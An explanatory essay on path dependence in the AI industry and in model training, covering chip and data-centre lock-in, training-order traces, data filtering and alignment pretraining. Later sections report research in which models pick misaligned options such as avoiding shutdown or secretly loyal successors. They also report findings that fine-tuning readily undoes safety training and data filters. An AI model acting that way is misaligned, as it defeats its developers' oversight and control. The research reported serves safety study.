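Hysteresis also needs assets that lose value when idle. If the developer could shelve its adapted code and find it in working order three years later, it would stop using the second supplier whenever the saving fell below 1 and start again whenever the saving rose above 1, without paying the 4 again. It would never have a reason to keep using the supplier at a loss. Code does lose value when idle, because the chips, the supporting software and the developer's own methods change while nobody is maintaining it. In the insider model, losing a say in the wage bargain has the same effect.

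Finally, the decision-makers have to compare costs with prospects, which a developer that keeps its supplier out of habit does not do. (A firm's chips and contracts may also fit these conditions much better than the models it trains do.)

Even where all of this holds, the sunk cost matters only if the firm could otherwise avoid it. If the developer has to rewrite its code for next year's chips whoever makes them, the relevant *k* is only the *extra* cost of writing it for a different supplier. Lock-in is therefore often weaker than it appears in an industry that replaces its equipment and models quickly.

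### Chips and the code written for them

Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is the standard account of how hardware has constrained AI research. An idea wins this lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks, whose central ideas existed by the 1980s but did badly on the general-purpose processors of the time. Graphics chips, originally made for video games, turned out to suit neural networks. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team performed the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

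That history shows that hardware can delay an idea for decades, and that the delay can end. Hooker worried in 2020 that increasingly specialised chips would make it more expensive to try ideas that don't suit them. Researchers choose methods that run well on existing chips, and chipmakers design new chips for those methods, which creates increasing returns across the two markets.

The software written for chips is closer to Dixit's model. Nvidia released CUDA, its system for programming its graphics chips, in 2007, and researchers have since accumulated a very large amount of code and experience with it. The cost of adapting that code to a rival's chips is sunk, and the adapted code decays without maintenance.

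But the largest developers have paid this cost. Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, and Anthropic said in October 2025 that it was using chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Dixit's model may explain why size matters, since the cost of adapting code is roughly fixed while the saving grows with the number of chips. If the second supplier is 5% cheaper, the developer in the example needs to spend $28 million a year on chips before moving pays, or $41 million if volatility is 20%. A university laboratory won't spend that much. A company that spends $1 billion would save $50 million a year, so moving would pay even if porting cost many times more than in the example.

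AI may be making such moves cheaper. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, describes systems that plan, write, test and revise software over many steps, so that code becomes an intermediate product generated from a specification. A developer with a good specification and good tests could have such a system rewrite its training code for another chip. The table above suggests that the band would shrink proportionally less than the cost, since a tenfold fall in the cost still leaves a third of the band when the saving is uncertain. Schieferdecker also expects new path dependencies, because control over the tools and knowledge that produce software becomes more important as AI does more of the work. For example, a firm that uses a coding model to become less dependent on its chip supplier might become dependent on the model's supplier.

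### Data centres and the transformer

Data centres fit all three conditions. Most of a data centre's cost is sunk once the building, power connection and chips are in place, and the chips become obsolete whether or not anyone uses them. The owner will therefore keep running the data centre as long as revenue covers electricity, staff and maintenance, even if they would never build the same one again.

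*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey projection that worldwide demand for data-centre capacity will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts by 2030, with AI accounting for around 70% of it. The paper lists path dependencies among the ways AI's environmental harm could spread. Its evidence is a literature review and six illustrative interviews, so it supports the claim that the mechanism exists better than any estimate of its size.

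If demand for AI fell short of expectations, the world would have a lot of cheap computing power for some years, which would make methods that use a lot of computing more attractive. This would constrain how much computing the industry uses, but hardly the purposes it serves, since the same data center can train a model with or without virology data. Part of the constraint would fade within several years as the chips became obsolete, but the buildings and power connections would last for decades.

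The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a harder case. It became the basis of nearly all large language models. A transformer compares each fragment of a passage with the others, which takes a lot of the kind of arithmetic that graphics chips do well. It may therefore be a winner of Hooker's lottery, and each year of work on chips, software and training methods for transformers makes other designs less attractive.

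A developer can leave its old transformer weights behind and choose a new design whenever it starts a new pretraining run. But the new design may fail at full scale, and such a failure is becoming more expensive. According to figures that Schön and colleagues cite, the cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 and will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. Each developer therefore has good reason to keep using the safe design and wait for another developer to try the untested one.

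Developers have nevertheless started to replace parts of the transformer. In three of every four layers, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, replaces the usual comparison step with one that needs less computation. Changing the design piece by piece avoids most of the risk of switching all at once. Outsiders can't tell how far this has gone in 2026, because the leading American developers rarely publish their designs. The transformer may also still be the best design available, in which case the reason for choosing it remains and its dominance is not hysteresis.

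### The lead changes hands

If being ahead made it easier to stay ahead, the company with the best model should pull further away from its rivals. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch counted 17 changes of lead since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

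This count exaggerates the turnover among companies, because it includes cases where a company replaced its own leading model. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories since GPT-4. Some of those changes may be noise. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in 2026, the scores were 161 and 160, according to ProPakistani, while Epoch AI gives an uncertainty range of about 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro. But Anthropic had last led with a model from June 2024, and going that long without the lead evidently did not stop it from catching up.

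The economist DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, concludes that the AI market is no longer winner-take-all if the top model's lead over the rest really has shrunk from 26% to 6%. These percentages mean little because the index has no natural zero, so a different choice of scale would change them. Measuring how far the other models lag in time gives a gap that is easier to interpret.

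Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are a few months behind. Epoch AI earlier estimated the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on the index, and estimates it at four months and 8 points for the period since January 2026. The gap is small, but these estimates don't show it closing. It can also be larger on particular skills, such as reasoning about furniture assembly, where open models are about seven months behind on one test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that two recent open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. A supplier has limited power to keep customers who could download something nearly as good within months.

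Leadership is more stable at the level of countries. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models were behind by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. This persistence isn't evidence of hysteresis, because the causes of the American lead are still present. The United States still has more advanced chips and more investment.

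### Why customers may stay anyway

The lead in model quality can change hands without customers being free to switch suppliers. Two 2025 surveys by investment firms suggest that many customers use several suppliers but few abandon one. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers and found that 37% were using five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that only 11% of its respondents had switched suppliers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. Both surveys are old by the standards of this market, and both firms have a financial interest in the industry.

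The two findings are compatible. A customer that has already connected its software to several suppliers has paid the sunk cost of each connection, so it can send more work to whichever supplier is best that month. A customer with one supplier has to rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests before it can use another.

Switching suppliers is less worthwhile when competition keeps any one of them from staying ahead for long. Suppose a rival's model would save a customer $1 million a year for as long as it is ahead. If the lead lasts seven weeks, the saving is about $135,000, so a customer who would pay more than that to switch should wait for its own supplier to catch up. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows the reverse case, in which persistent shocks make entrenched firms more likely to leave.

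This inertia is much weaker than what kept typists on QWERTY. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) follows Arthur in attributing lock-in to learning effects, network externalities (a product becoming more useful as more people use it) and economies of scale. Much of what a user learns about writing instructions for one language model carries over to a rival's, and one company's use of a model does little to make it more useful to others. Economies of scale are large, but several suppliers are big enough to have them.

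Hila's own concern is dependence on AI in general. Each user who hands work to AI without checking the result may be acting sensibly, but if enough people do so, shared standards of evidence decline, and no individual can restore them. The argument is a theoretical model without data on how people behave, but it resembles Blanchard and Summers's point about lost skills. People who stop checking a kind of work may become worse at checking it, and switching suppliers would not bring the skill back.

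The AI industry shows hysteresis mainly in the infrastructure and technology beneath the models. It is strongest in data centres, and in chip software for buyers too small to justify adapting their code. Large developers can switch chip software. It is unclear whether the transformer shows hysteresis. There is little sign of it in which company has the best model, and only a moderate amount in which model a customer uses. However, a new leader usually relies on the same infrastructure and technology as the last, so the lead could keep changing hands without making it any cheaper to try a design that existing chips run badly.

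## Does a model keep traces of the order in which it was trained?

Unlike economic hysteresis, which works through firms' decisions, the effects of earlier training can persist without anyone deciding anything, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

In AI safety, path dependence usually means how much a finished model's behaviour depends on the details of its training. At one extreme, two runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and often the order of the data, learn different internal mechanisms early on. Later training builds on those mechanisms without deleting them, so the finished models behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. At the other extreme, training keeps replacing old mechanisms with better ones, and every run ends in much the same place.

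Strong and weak path dependence would each help with some safety problems and make others worse. Suppose researchers can check a model's honesty only while it is weak enough for them to follow what it is doing. If path dependence is strong, a model that passes halfway through training will probably still be honest at the end, and a small correction to one that fails may last. If path dependence is weak, the model could reorganise late in training and lose honesty that had looked stable.

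Weak path dependence is better when one laboratory wants to copy another's safe recipe. If small details matter, the second laboratory might follow the recipe with a slightly different batch size and get a model with different goals. All runs might also settle on the same mechanisms early in training, in which case the halfway check and the copied recipe would both work.

### A short nudge with a long effect

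In one demonstration on toy data, a brief change early in training had a lasting effect. A two-layer network, 500 neurons wide, learns to separate classes of points. Ordinary training produces one decision boundary, and adding an L1 regulariser, which penalises the total size of the weights, produces another. If the regulariser is on for about the first 100 steps and then off, for at least the next 5,000 steps the network keeps a boundary that ordinary training would not have produced.

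The example also weakens a common argument against path dependence, that runs with different seeds usually give similar results. If only one random start in 10¹⁵ led to a particular outcome, nobody would ever see that outcome by repeating the run with new seeds. But picking out one possibility in 10¹⁵ takes only about 50 yes-or-no choices, since 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵, and a deliberate change to the training settings can easily narrow the possibilities that much.

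Such a process may not count as path dependent if the term is defined by what happens under ordinary random variation, which is a reasonable definition. But a developer who wants to know whether a different choice would have changed the outcome has to consider deliberate changes too.

### Reading the training order from a finished model

Language models keep traces of the order of their training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect them. Developers usually shuffle their training text, so a passage's position in the run has nothing to do with its content. An unrelated model should therefore predict early and late passages equally well. If a model predicts the later ones slightly better, it was probably derived from that run.

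Researchers tested 41 models for traces of the order of their training data. The models were fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) from two families with public training data, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six, the odds of such a strong pattern arising by chance were at most about one in 100 million. One OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the data after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The test also suggested that the documentation for a Pythia model popular with researchers listed the wrong training dataset.

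The effect is tiny. The correlation between a passage's position in the training order and its predictability was typically between 0.001 and 0.1, and even at 0.1 the order accounts for only about 1% of the variation in predictability. This explains why *Pythia* (2023), which introduced that model family, found that training order had little impact on memorisation. It counted the passages a model had memorised, whereas Kuditipudi and colleagues added up small shifts in probability over as many as a million passages.

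The traces can be much clearer when the data arrives in distinct stages. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another. They replaced each name with a random alias so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. Using the model's internal activity, a simple classifier could then tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including aliases the classifier had never seen.

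Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together, so the training did not favour keeping them apart. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. When they mixed the sets from the start, the classifier did no better than guessing. They suggest that training may leave such distinctions in place because the distinctions don't interfere with the task. If so, most of these traces are probably harmless, although one that makes no difference to the training task could still affect behaviour elsewhere.

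### Sliding back towards pretraining

A more worrying possibility is that safety training wears off because the model returns to what it learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. Then they trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones, which moves a model back towards pretraining. They also trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones.

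Going back gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons. On a dataset of general instructions, for example, the error for Llama 2 7B was 0.159 going back one checkpoint and 0.202 going forward. Some gaps were negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also use different answers as targets, so part of the difference may be because earlier checkpoints produce more predictable text.

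A second experiment is closer to what developers worry about. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the most safe answers were the safest before the unsafe fine-tuning but ended up the least safe after it. Their safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

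They explain this by comparing datasets to springs of different stiffness, joined end to end. A larger dataset is a stiffer spring, so it gives way less under the same force. In symbols,

*F* ∝ |*D*ᵢ| × Δ*D*ᵢ,

where |*D*ᵢ| is the size of a dataset and Δ*D*ᵢ is the change in how far the model's predictions are from it. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times larger than the safety data, a little training on something else should change the model's fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much.

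The formula doesn't match the second experiment well, because it implies that more safety data should make safety harder to undo. It also ignores order, because the theorem behind it describes a model fitted to all the datasets at once. Its prediction would be the same if the safety data had come first. The pull towards pretraining would then be an example of Page's "phat dependence", in which totals matter but order doesn't.

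The experiments suggest that safety training is easy to undo, whatever the explanation. A developer is therefore less bound by its past choices in post-training, but it is also more likely to damage a model's safety training by accident. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples, and proposes that the examples furthest from the safe model's own predictions do the most to undo its safety training. A developer might therefore protect earlier safety training by leaving those examples out of later fine-tuning.

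### Models that become harder to teach

Researchers had already noticed that early training can make a network worse at learning later. In 2019, Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto described critical learning periods in image networks. If they trained a network on blurred pictures for too long before switching to sharp ones, it never reached normal accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) used the word "ossification" for a similar problem in small language models. Pretraining on text could leave them worse at learning code from a large dataset than models trained from scratch.

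Later work on image networks found that repeated rounds of training on new data reduce their plasticity, or ability to keep learning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) cites several such studies from 2023 and 2024, but notes that there has been much less work on plasticity in language models.

The clearest evidence of lost plasticity in a language model comes from Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which has a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterwards it did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a reasoning test. After fine-tuning, it did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much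 pretraining.

The checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate (the size of each training step) was falling, which could explain some of the difference. Springer and colleagues therefore trained much smaller models from scratch and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the finished weights did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. More pretraining improves a model but also makes it more fragile, and beyond some point the fragility outweighs the improvement.

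OLMo-7B showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. OLMo-1B got worse after about 2.5 trillion, or 2,500 tokens per parameter. Nobody knows whether the decline depends on this ratio, but if it does, a model with 7 billion parameters would reach the same point at about 17.5 trillion tokens, only slightly more than the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3 8B.

These results are hard to reconcile with the spring theory. Under that theory, longer pretraining should make a model's fit to its pretraining text harder to disturb, but Springer and colleagues found that it made the fit easier to disturb. Both groups did find that the same later training has different effects depending on how much pretraining came before.

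Han and colleagues found that a developer can reduce the problem during pretraining. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Models pretrained with weight decay above the usual 0.1 generally did better after fine-tuning. In one group of models, trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the best score at the end of pretraining, but 0.3 gave the best after fine-tuning. A developer that compares models only by their pretraining scores may therefore choose one that does worse after fine-tuning.

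### Repeating the run with another seed

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads, mechanisms that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. They found that models of many sizes form these heads suddenly and at around the same point in training. This suggests that the sequence of learning is much the same in every run.

Newer comparisons show more variation. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked when Pythia models learned to continue a repeated sequence. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned, but at different points in training, and the larger models learned earlier on average.

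The ability appeared abruptly, when the model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the previous checkpoint, which gave it most of the ability. In this case, chance affects when a large model learns something, and in a small model it also affects whether the model learns it at all.

Larger models may have the same problem with harder abilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that when a model is only just large enough for an ability, training runs fall into two clusters, one that acquires the ability and one that doesn't. Repeating a large pretraining run is expensive, so its experiments reset the top layer of two Qwen models to random weights and continued training, 80 times for each mixture of data. This method probably understates the effect of a new seed, because the lower layers keep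 what they learned in the original run.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how closely Pythia models with different seeds agree about the next token. Agreement goes through four phases:

| Training step | What the models predict | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All tokens about equally likely | Barely changes |
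| 16 to 256 | Common tokens, whatever the context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that start to depend on context | Falls sharply |
| After 2,000 | Tokens that fit the context better | Rises slowly, and faster in larger models |

The first three phases take up less than 2% of a full run. The models get better at predicting text throughout, even while they are diverging from each other. The smallest models end up about as far apart as they started. On rare words, the models agree less at the end than at the beginning.

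Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that networks with equal training performance may generalise differently. Similarly, models that do equally well on safety tests may behave differently elsewhere, because the tests cover only a small share of the situations a model will meet.

All of these seed comparisons use models far smaller than frontier models. The trend with size suggests that frontier models would agree more on easy predictions, but it doesn't show how much they would differ on rare ones.

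### Late changes that replace early learning

A network sometimes changes how it solves a task long after it seems to have finished learning. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, shows no improvement on new ones for a long time, and then starts getting them right. In the best-studied case, modular addition (which works like adding hours on a clock), a general method eventually replaces the memorised answers, so a check halfway through training would have found a mechanism that later disappeared.

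Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a theory that could explain such replacements. Each candidate solution has a cost of roughly

*Ln* + λ log *n*,

where *n* is the number of examples, *L* is the average error per example and λ measures the solution's complexity. The solution with the lowest cost wins. Suppose a simple solution has an error 0.01 higher than a complex one, but its λ is 50 lower. The simple solution wins as long as 0.01*n* is less than 50 log *n*, which is true up to about 55,000 examples. After that, the complex solution wins.

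The theory describes an idealised learner that compares all possible settings of the weights at once. For such a learner, the order of learning would hardly matter, because enough data would overturn the early solution in every run. But real training moves from one setting to a nearby one, so it may never reach the better solution.

Some differences between models can also remain after a late change in training. *Same features, different encodings* compared grokking with steady learning on three simple tasks, including modular addition and recognising handwritten digits. Models learned the same features either way but encoded them differently.

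Another reason to expect little path dependence is that low-error paths often connect separately trained networks. Since 2018, researchers have found curved paths along which one network's weights can gradually change into another's without the error rising much. This suggests that different runs end up in one large valley of low error rather than in separate pits. However, training moves downhill and the valley floor is nearly flat, so two runs may stay where they entered and behave differently on inputs outside the data used to measure error.

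### It depends on the training procedure

Some training procedures are probably path dependent and others aren't, which would explain much of the apparent conflict in this evidence. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, showed this difference with small image networks. They varied the size of the random starting weights and measured how much the average accuracy on new images changed.

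With a plain method and a low learning rate, accuracy ranged from about 85% for the smallest starting weights to about 59% for the largest, even though every group averaged over 99.5% on its training images. Extending the run from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 hardly changed the gap. Changing the recipe did, as these results for batches of 128 images show:

| Recipe | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
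|---|---|
| Plain method, low learning rate | 26.5 |
| Learning rate 10 times higher | 23.8 |
| Learning rate 100 times higher | 8.1 |
| Learning rate 10 times higher, with strong weight decay | 0.3 |
| Adam (adjusts the step size for each weight), low learning rate | 4.3 |
| Well-tuned standard recipe | 0.0 |

Weight decay gradually erases the contribution of a model's starting weights. With a learning rate η and a decay setting λ, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ before adding the new update. If η and λ are both 0.01, the contribution of the starting weights halves in log 0.5/log 0.9999, or about 6,900 steps. With a learning rate ten times lower, it takes about 69,000 steps. Without weight decay, this kind of erasure doesn't happen, however long training lasts.

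Das and colleagues tested only one kind of trace, and only in image networks. Language-model developers commonly use AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, so their models probably keep little trace of the size of their starting weights. But OLMo keeps a faint trace of the order of its training data, so other traces can survive modern training.

If path dependence depends on the training procedure, developers have some control over it. A developer that relies on checks partway through training could look for settings that preserve early learning, while one that wants to reproduce another laboratory's model could look for settings that erase it. Confirming a reproduction would be difficult, because the two models would have to agree on practically every input, and a single reliable difference would show that the runs had different outcomes.

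### When a model produces its own training data

In pretraining, the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task and training strengthens those that score well, so its present behaviour shapes the data it learns from next. This may make reinforcement learning more path dependent than pretraining. (A model's output can also shape other models, if developers train them on it.)

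Suppose two methods work equally well on a type of problem, and a model happens to use one of them 60% of the time. It will get about 60% of its rewards from that method, which can make the model use it more often, much as drawing a maroon ball from Pólya's urn makes the next maroon more likely. A method that the model never tries gets no reward, even if it would work better. The same can happen when a developer trains a model on reasoning that the model wrote itself.

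Reinforcement learning experiments often give quite different results with different seeds. This may be because each model learns from data it produced itself, but noisy scores could have the same effect. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training many copies of one checkpoint with different seeds, half on their own attempts and half on a fixed set of attempts, with the same scoring for both. If self-produced data is the cause, the copies in the first half should end up more different from one another than those in the second.

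## Do choices about training data limit what later training can do?

A developer that filters virology out of a model's training data and then publishes the weights hopes this will limit what later training can do. Anyone can fine-tune the published model on virology papers, so the filter protects against misuse only if such fine-tuning works poorly. But the developer would then also struggle to add virology back if it later wanted a model that could help with vaccines. Experiments in which researchers try to undo such a filter therefore also test how easily the developer could reverse it.

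### Taking knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to collect 6,178 technical terms from papers on subjects related to biological weapons. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In weaker versions, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones.

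They tested the models on multiple-choice questions used as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strongly filtered one 35% (guessing would score 25%). In a harder format that shows one answer at a time, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. On a broad test of general knowledge, it scored 43% and the unfiltered model 45%.

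O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models. They fine-tuned them on two passes through 24,453 relevant papers, totaling 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted for the whole run, over ten times longer than models with the best post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid it, but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

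This is good evidence that the filter hinders outsiders, but weaker evidence that it limits the developer. If the removed documents were of average length, the filter took out about 42 billion tokens, and the fine-tuning put back less than 1% of that amount. The developer still has all the removed text and could add it during midtraining. O'Brien and colleagues tried four combinations of stronger and weaker filters, but every combination filtered both pretraining and midtraining. They therefore didn't measure how much of the gap unfiltered midtraining would close, but they published the checkpoints needed to do so.

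The developer may not need to change the weights at all. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well. They suggest that a company could give trusted users access to a library of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else. For the vaccine project, that might be enough. (It also means that the filter offers little protection when the harmful material is easy to look up.)

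### Putting knowledge back

Later experiments suggest that models can very quickly regain some of what a filter removes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to keep biology. They compared dropping whole documents with dropping only the medical tokens within them. At the largest size, the model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

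Both filters had more effect on larger models. But larger models also needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to catch up with a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data.

*DETER* (2026) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo the effect of data filtering. A filtered model with 1.03 billion parameters matched its unfiltered counterpart on medical text after fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens, or about 0.0005% of its pretraining data. Adding a second method, which trains the model to predict medical text badly during pretraining, raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

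The 100,000-token result seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, whose models withstood 305 million tokens, most likely because the experiments measured different things. *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical text on average, which can improve as the model picks up vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on factual questions, and facts probably have to be learned one by one. A small unfiltered model also knows little medicine, so a filtered one can easily catch up with it. Both follow-ups used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance*, so neither shows whether its result would hold for frontier models.

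*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues mathematically that filtering harmful documents out of training data does not guarantee that a model will resist learning them later. If the filter catches every harmful document, the weights contain no information about those documents. This is written *I*(*D*; Θ) = 0, where *D* is the removed data, Θ is the weights, and *I* measures how much one reveals about the other. The equation does not determine how fast the model would learn the documents if someone later trained it on them.

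The paper demonstrates this with a trick that changes a model's weights but not its answers. A transformer decides which parts of a text to attend to by multiplying numbers called queries (*q*) by numbers called keys (*k*). Multiplying all the queries by α and dividing all the keys by α has no effect on the result, because

(α*q*) · (*k*/α) = *q* · *k*.

However, the rescaling does affect how the model responds to further training. After 293 training updates, a filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training material. With α set to 8, it reached 69.3%, about the same as an unfiltered model without the rescaling. These figures come from one set of short runs, but they show why a model's answers are not enough to predict how it will learn.

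Filtering can also affect later safety training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with the token filter refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The model with the document filter refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token filter helps because the model only has to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. But filtered models are worse at distinguishing one medical subject from another, so it would be harder for a developer to later allow neurology but refuse infectious disease.

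### Facts and dispositions

Filtering training data works less well for controlling how a model tends to behave than for controlling what it knows. Two 2025 studies, one by Pratyush Maini and colleagues and the other by Kenneth Li and colleagues, found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to trick into giving harmful answers. The researchers suggested that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

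O'Brien and colleagues propose that this applies to dispositions but not to facts. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never trained on those documents can't produce it. But a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without any precise knowledge. This hypothesis fits the evidence, and it implies that a developer who wants to change a disposition should consider what data to add as well as what to remove.

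Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested both. People write a great deal about AI systems that deceive or escape their makers, and a model trained on this text might learn that an AI system is supposed to behave that way. Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 50 billion of midtraining data, in four versions:

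- The unfiltered model had ordinary web text.
- The filtered model had the same text without most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data.
- A third model had the unfiltered text plus invented documents about AI systems that make misaligned choices (choices that go against what their developers intended), such as avoiding shutdown. These made up about 1% of the data.
- A fourth had the same proportion of invented documents about AI systems that considered such choices and rejected them.

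The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two actions to choose from, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the invented documents covered these same scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbook material that Tice and colleagues held back when they generated the documents.

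After measuring the base models, they gave all four the same post-training, with about two million sample conversations followed by about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The last column of the table gives results for prompts that describe the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions | Article questions after post-training |
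|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misalignment text added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Alignment text added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The alignment text had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. Post-training reduced the gap between the model trained on that text and the unfiltered one from 36 points to 25. The choice of data therefore changed the outcome, and most of the difference remained after a fairly ordinary round of later training.

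The other models' scores are harder to interpret. The base models scored 45% and 51%, close to the 50% expected from picking at random, so they may simply not have understood many of the questions. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so they can't tell how much the scores would vary with another random seed. A choice between two written options is also weak evidence of what a more capable model would do with real tools over a long task.

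Tice and colleagues also made little attempt to reverse the effect in post-training. Their safety examples dealt mainly with toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test covered deception and power-seeking. They also ran the test on OLMo 2 7B, a public model of similar size with much better general abilities. It chose the misaligned action only 8% of the time under the same prompt, though it hadn't been trained on their alignment text. A model evidently doesn't need that text to score low, so the 25-point gap may reflect the weakness of the post-training as much as the strength of the earlier data.

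### The same text at different times

Two of Tice and colleagues' results count against the idea that pretraining fixes a model's dispositions. After post-training, the model with added misalignment text was *less* misaligned than the unfiltered model, at 21% against 34%. A developer can also add alignment text late and still get most of the benefit.

To test late additions, they took the unfiltered pretraining checkpoint and added 500 million tokens of invented documents during midtraining, which is roughly the last 10% of base training. They also tried training for another billion tokens after midtraining, half from invented documents and half repeated from midtraining. The models with invented documents added throughout were trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of them.

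| When the invented text was added | Alignment text: before post-training | Alignment text: after | Misalignment text: before post-training | Misalignment text: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| After midtraining | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

In models tested before post-training, alignment text had the largest effect when it was added latest in the training run. In models tested after post-training, half a billion tokens added at the very end of that run worked as well as eleven times as much spread throughout it. Without the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, adding the text throughout did slightly better, with 13% misalignment compared with 15% for adding it only at the end.

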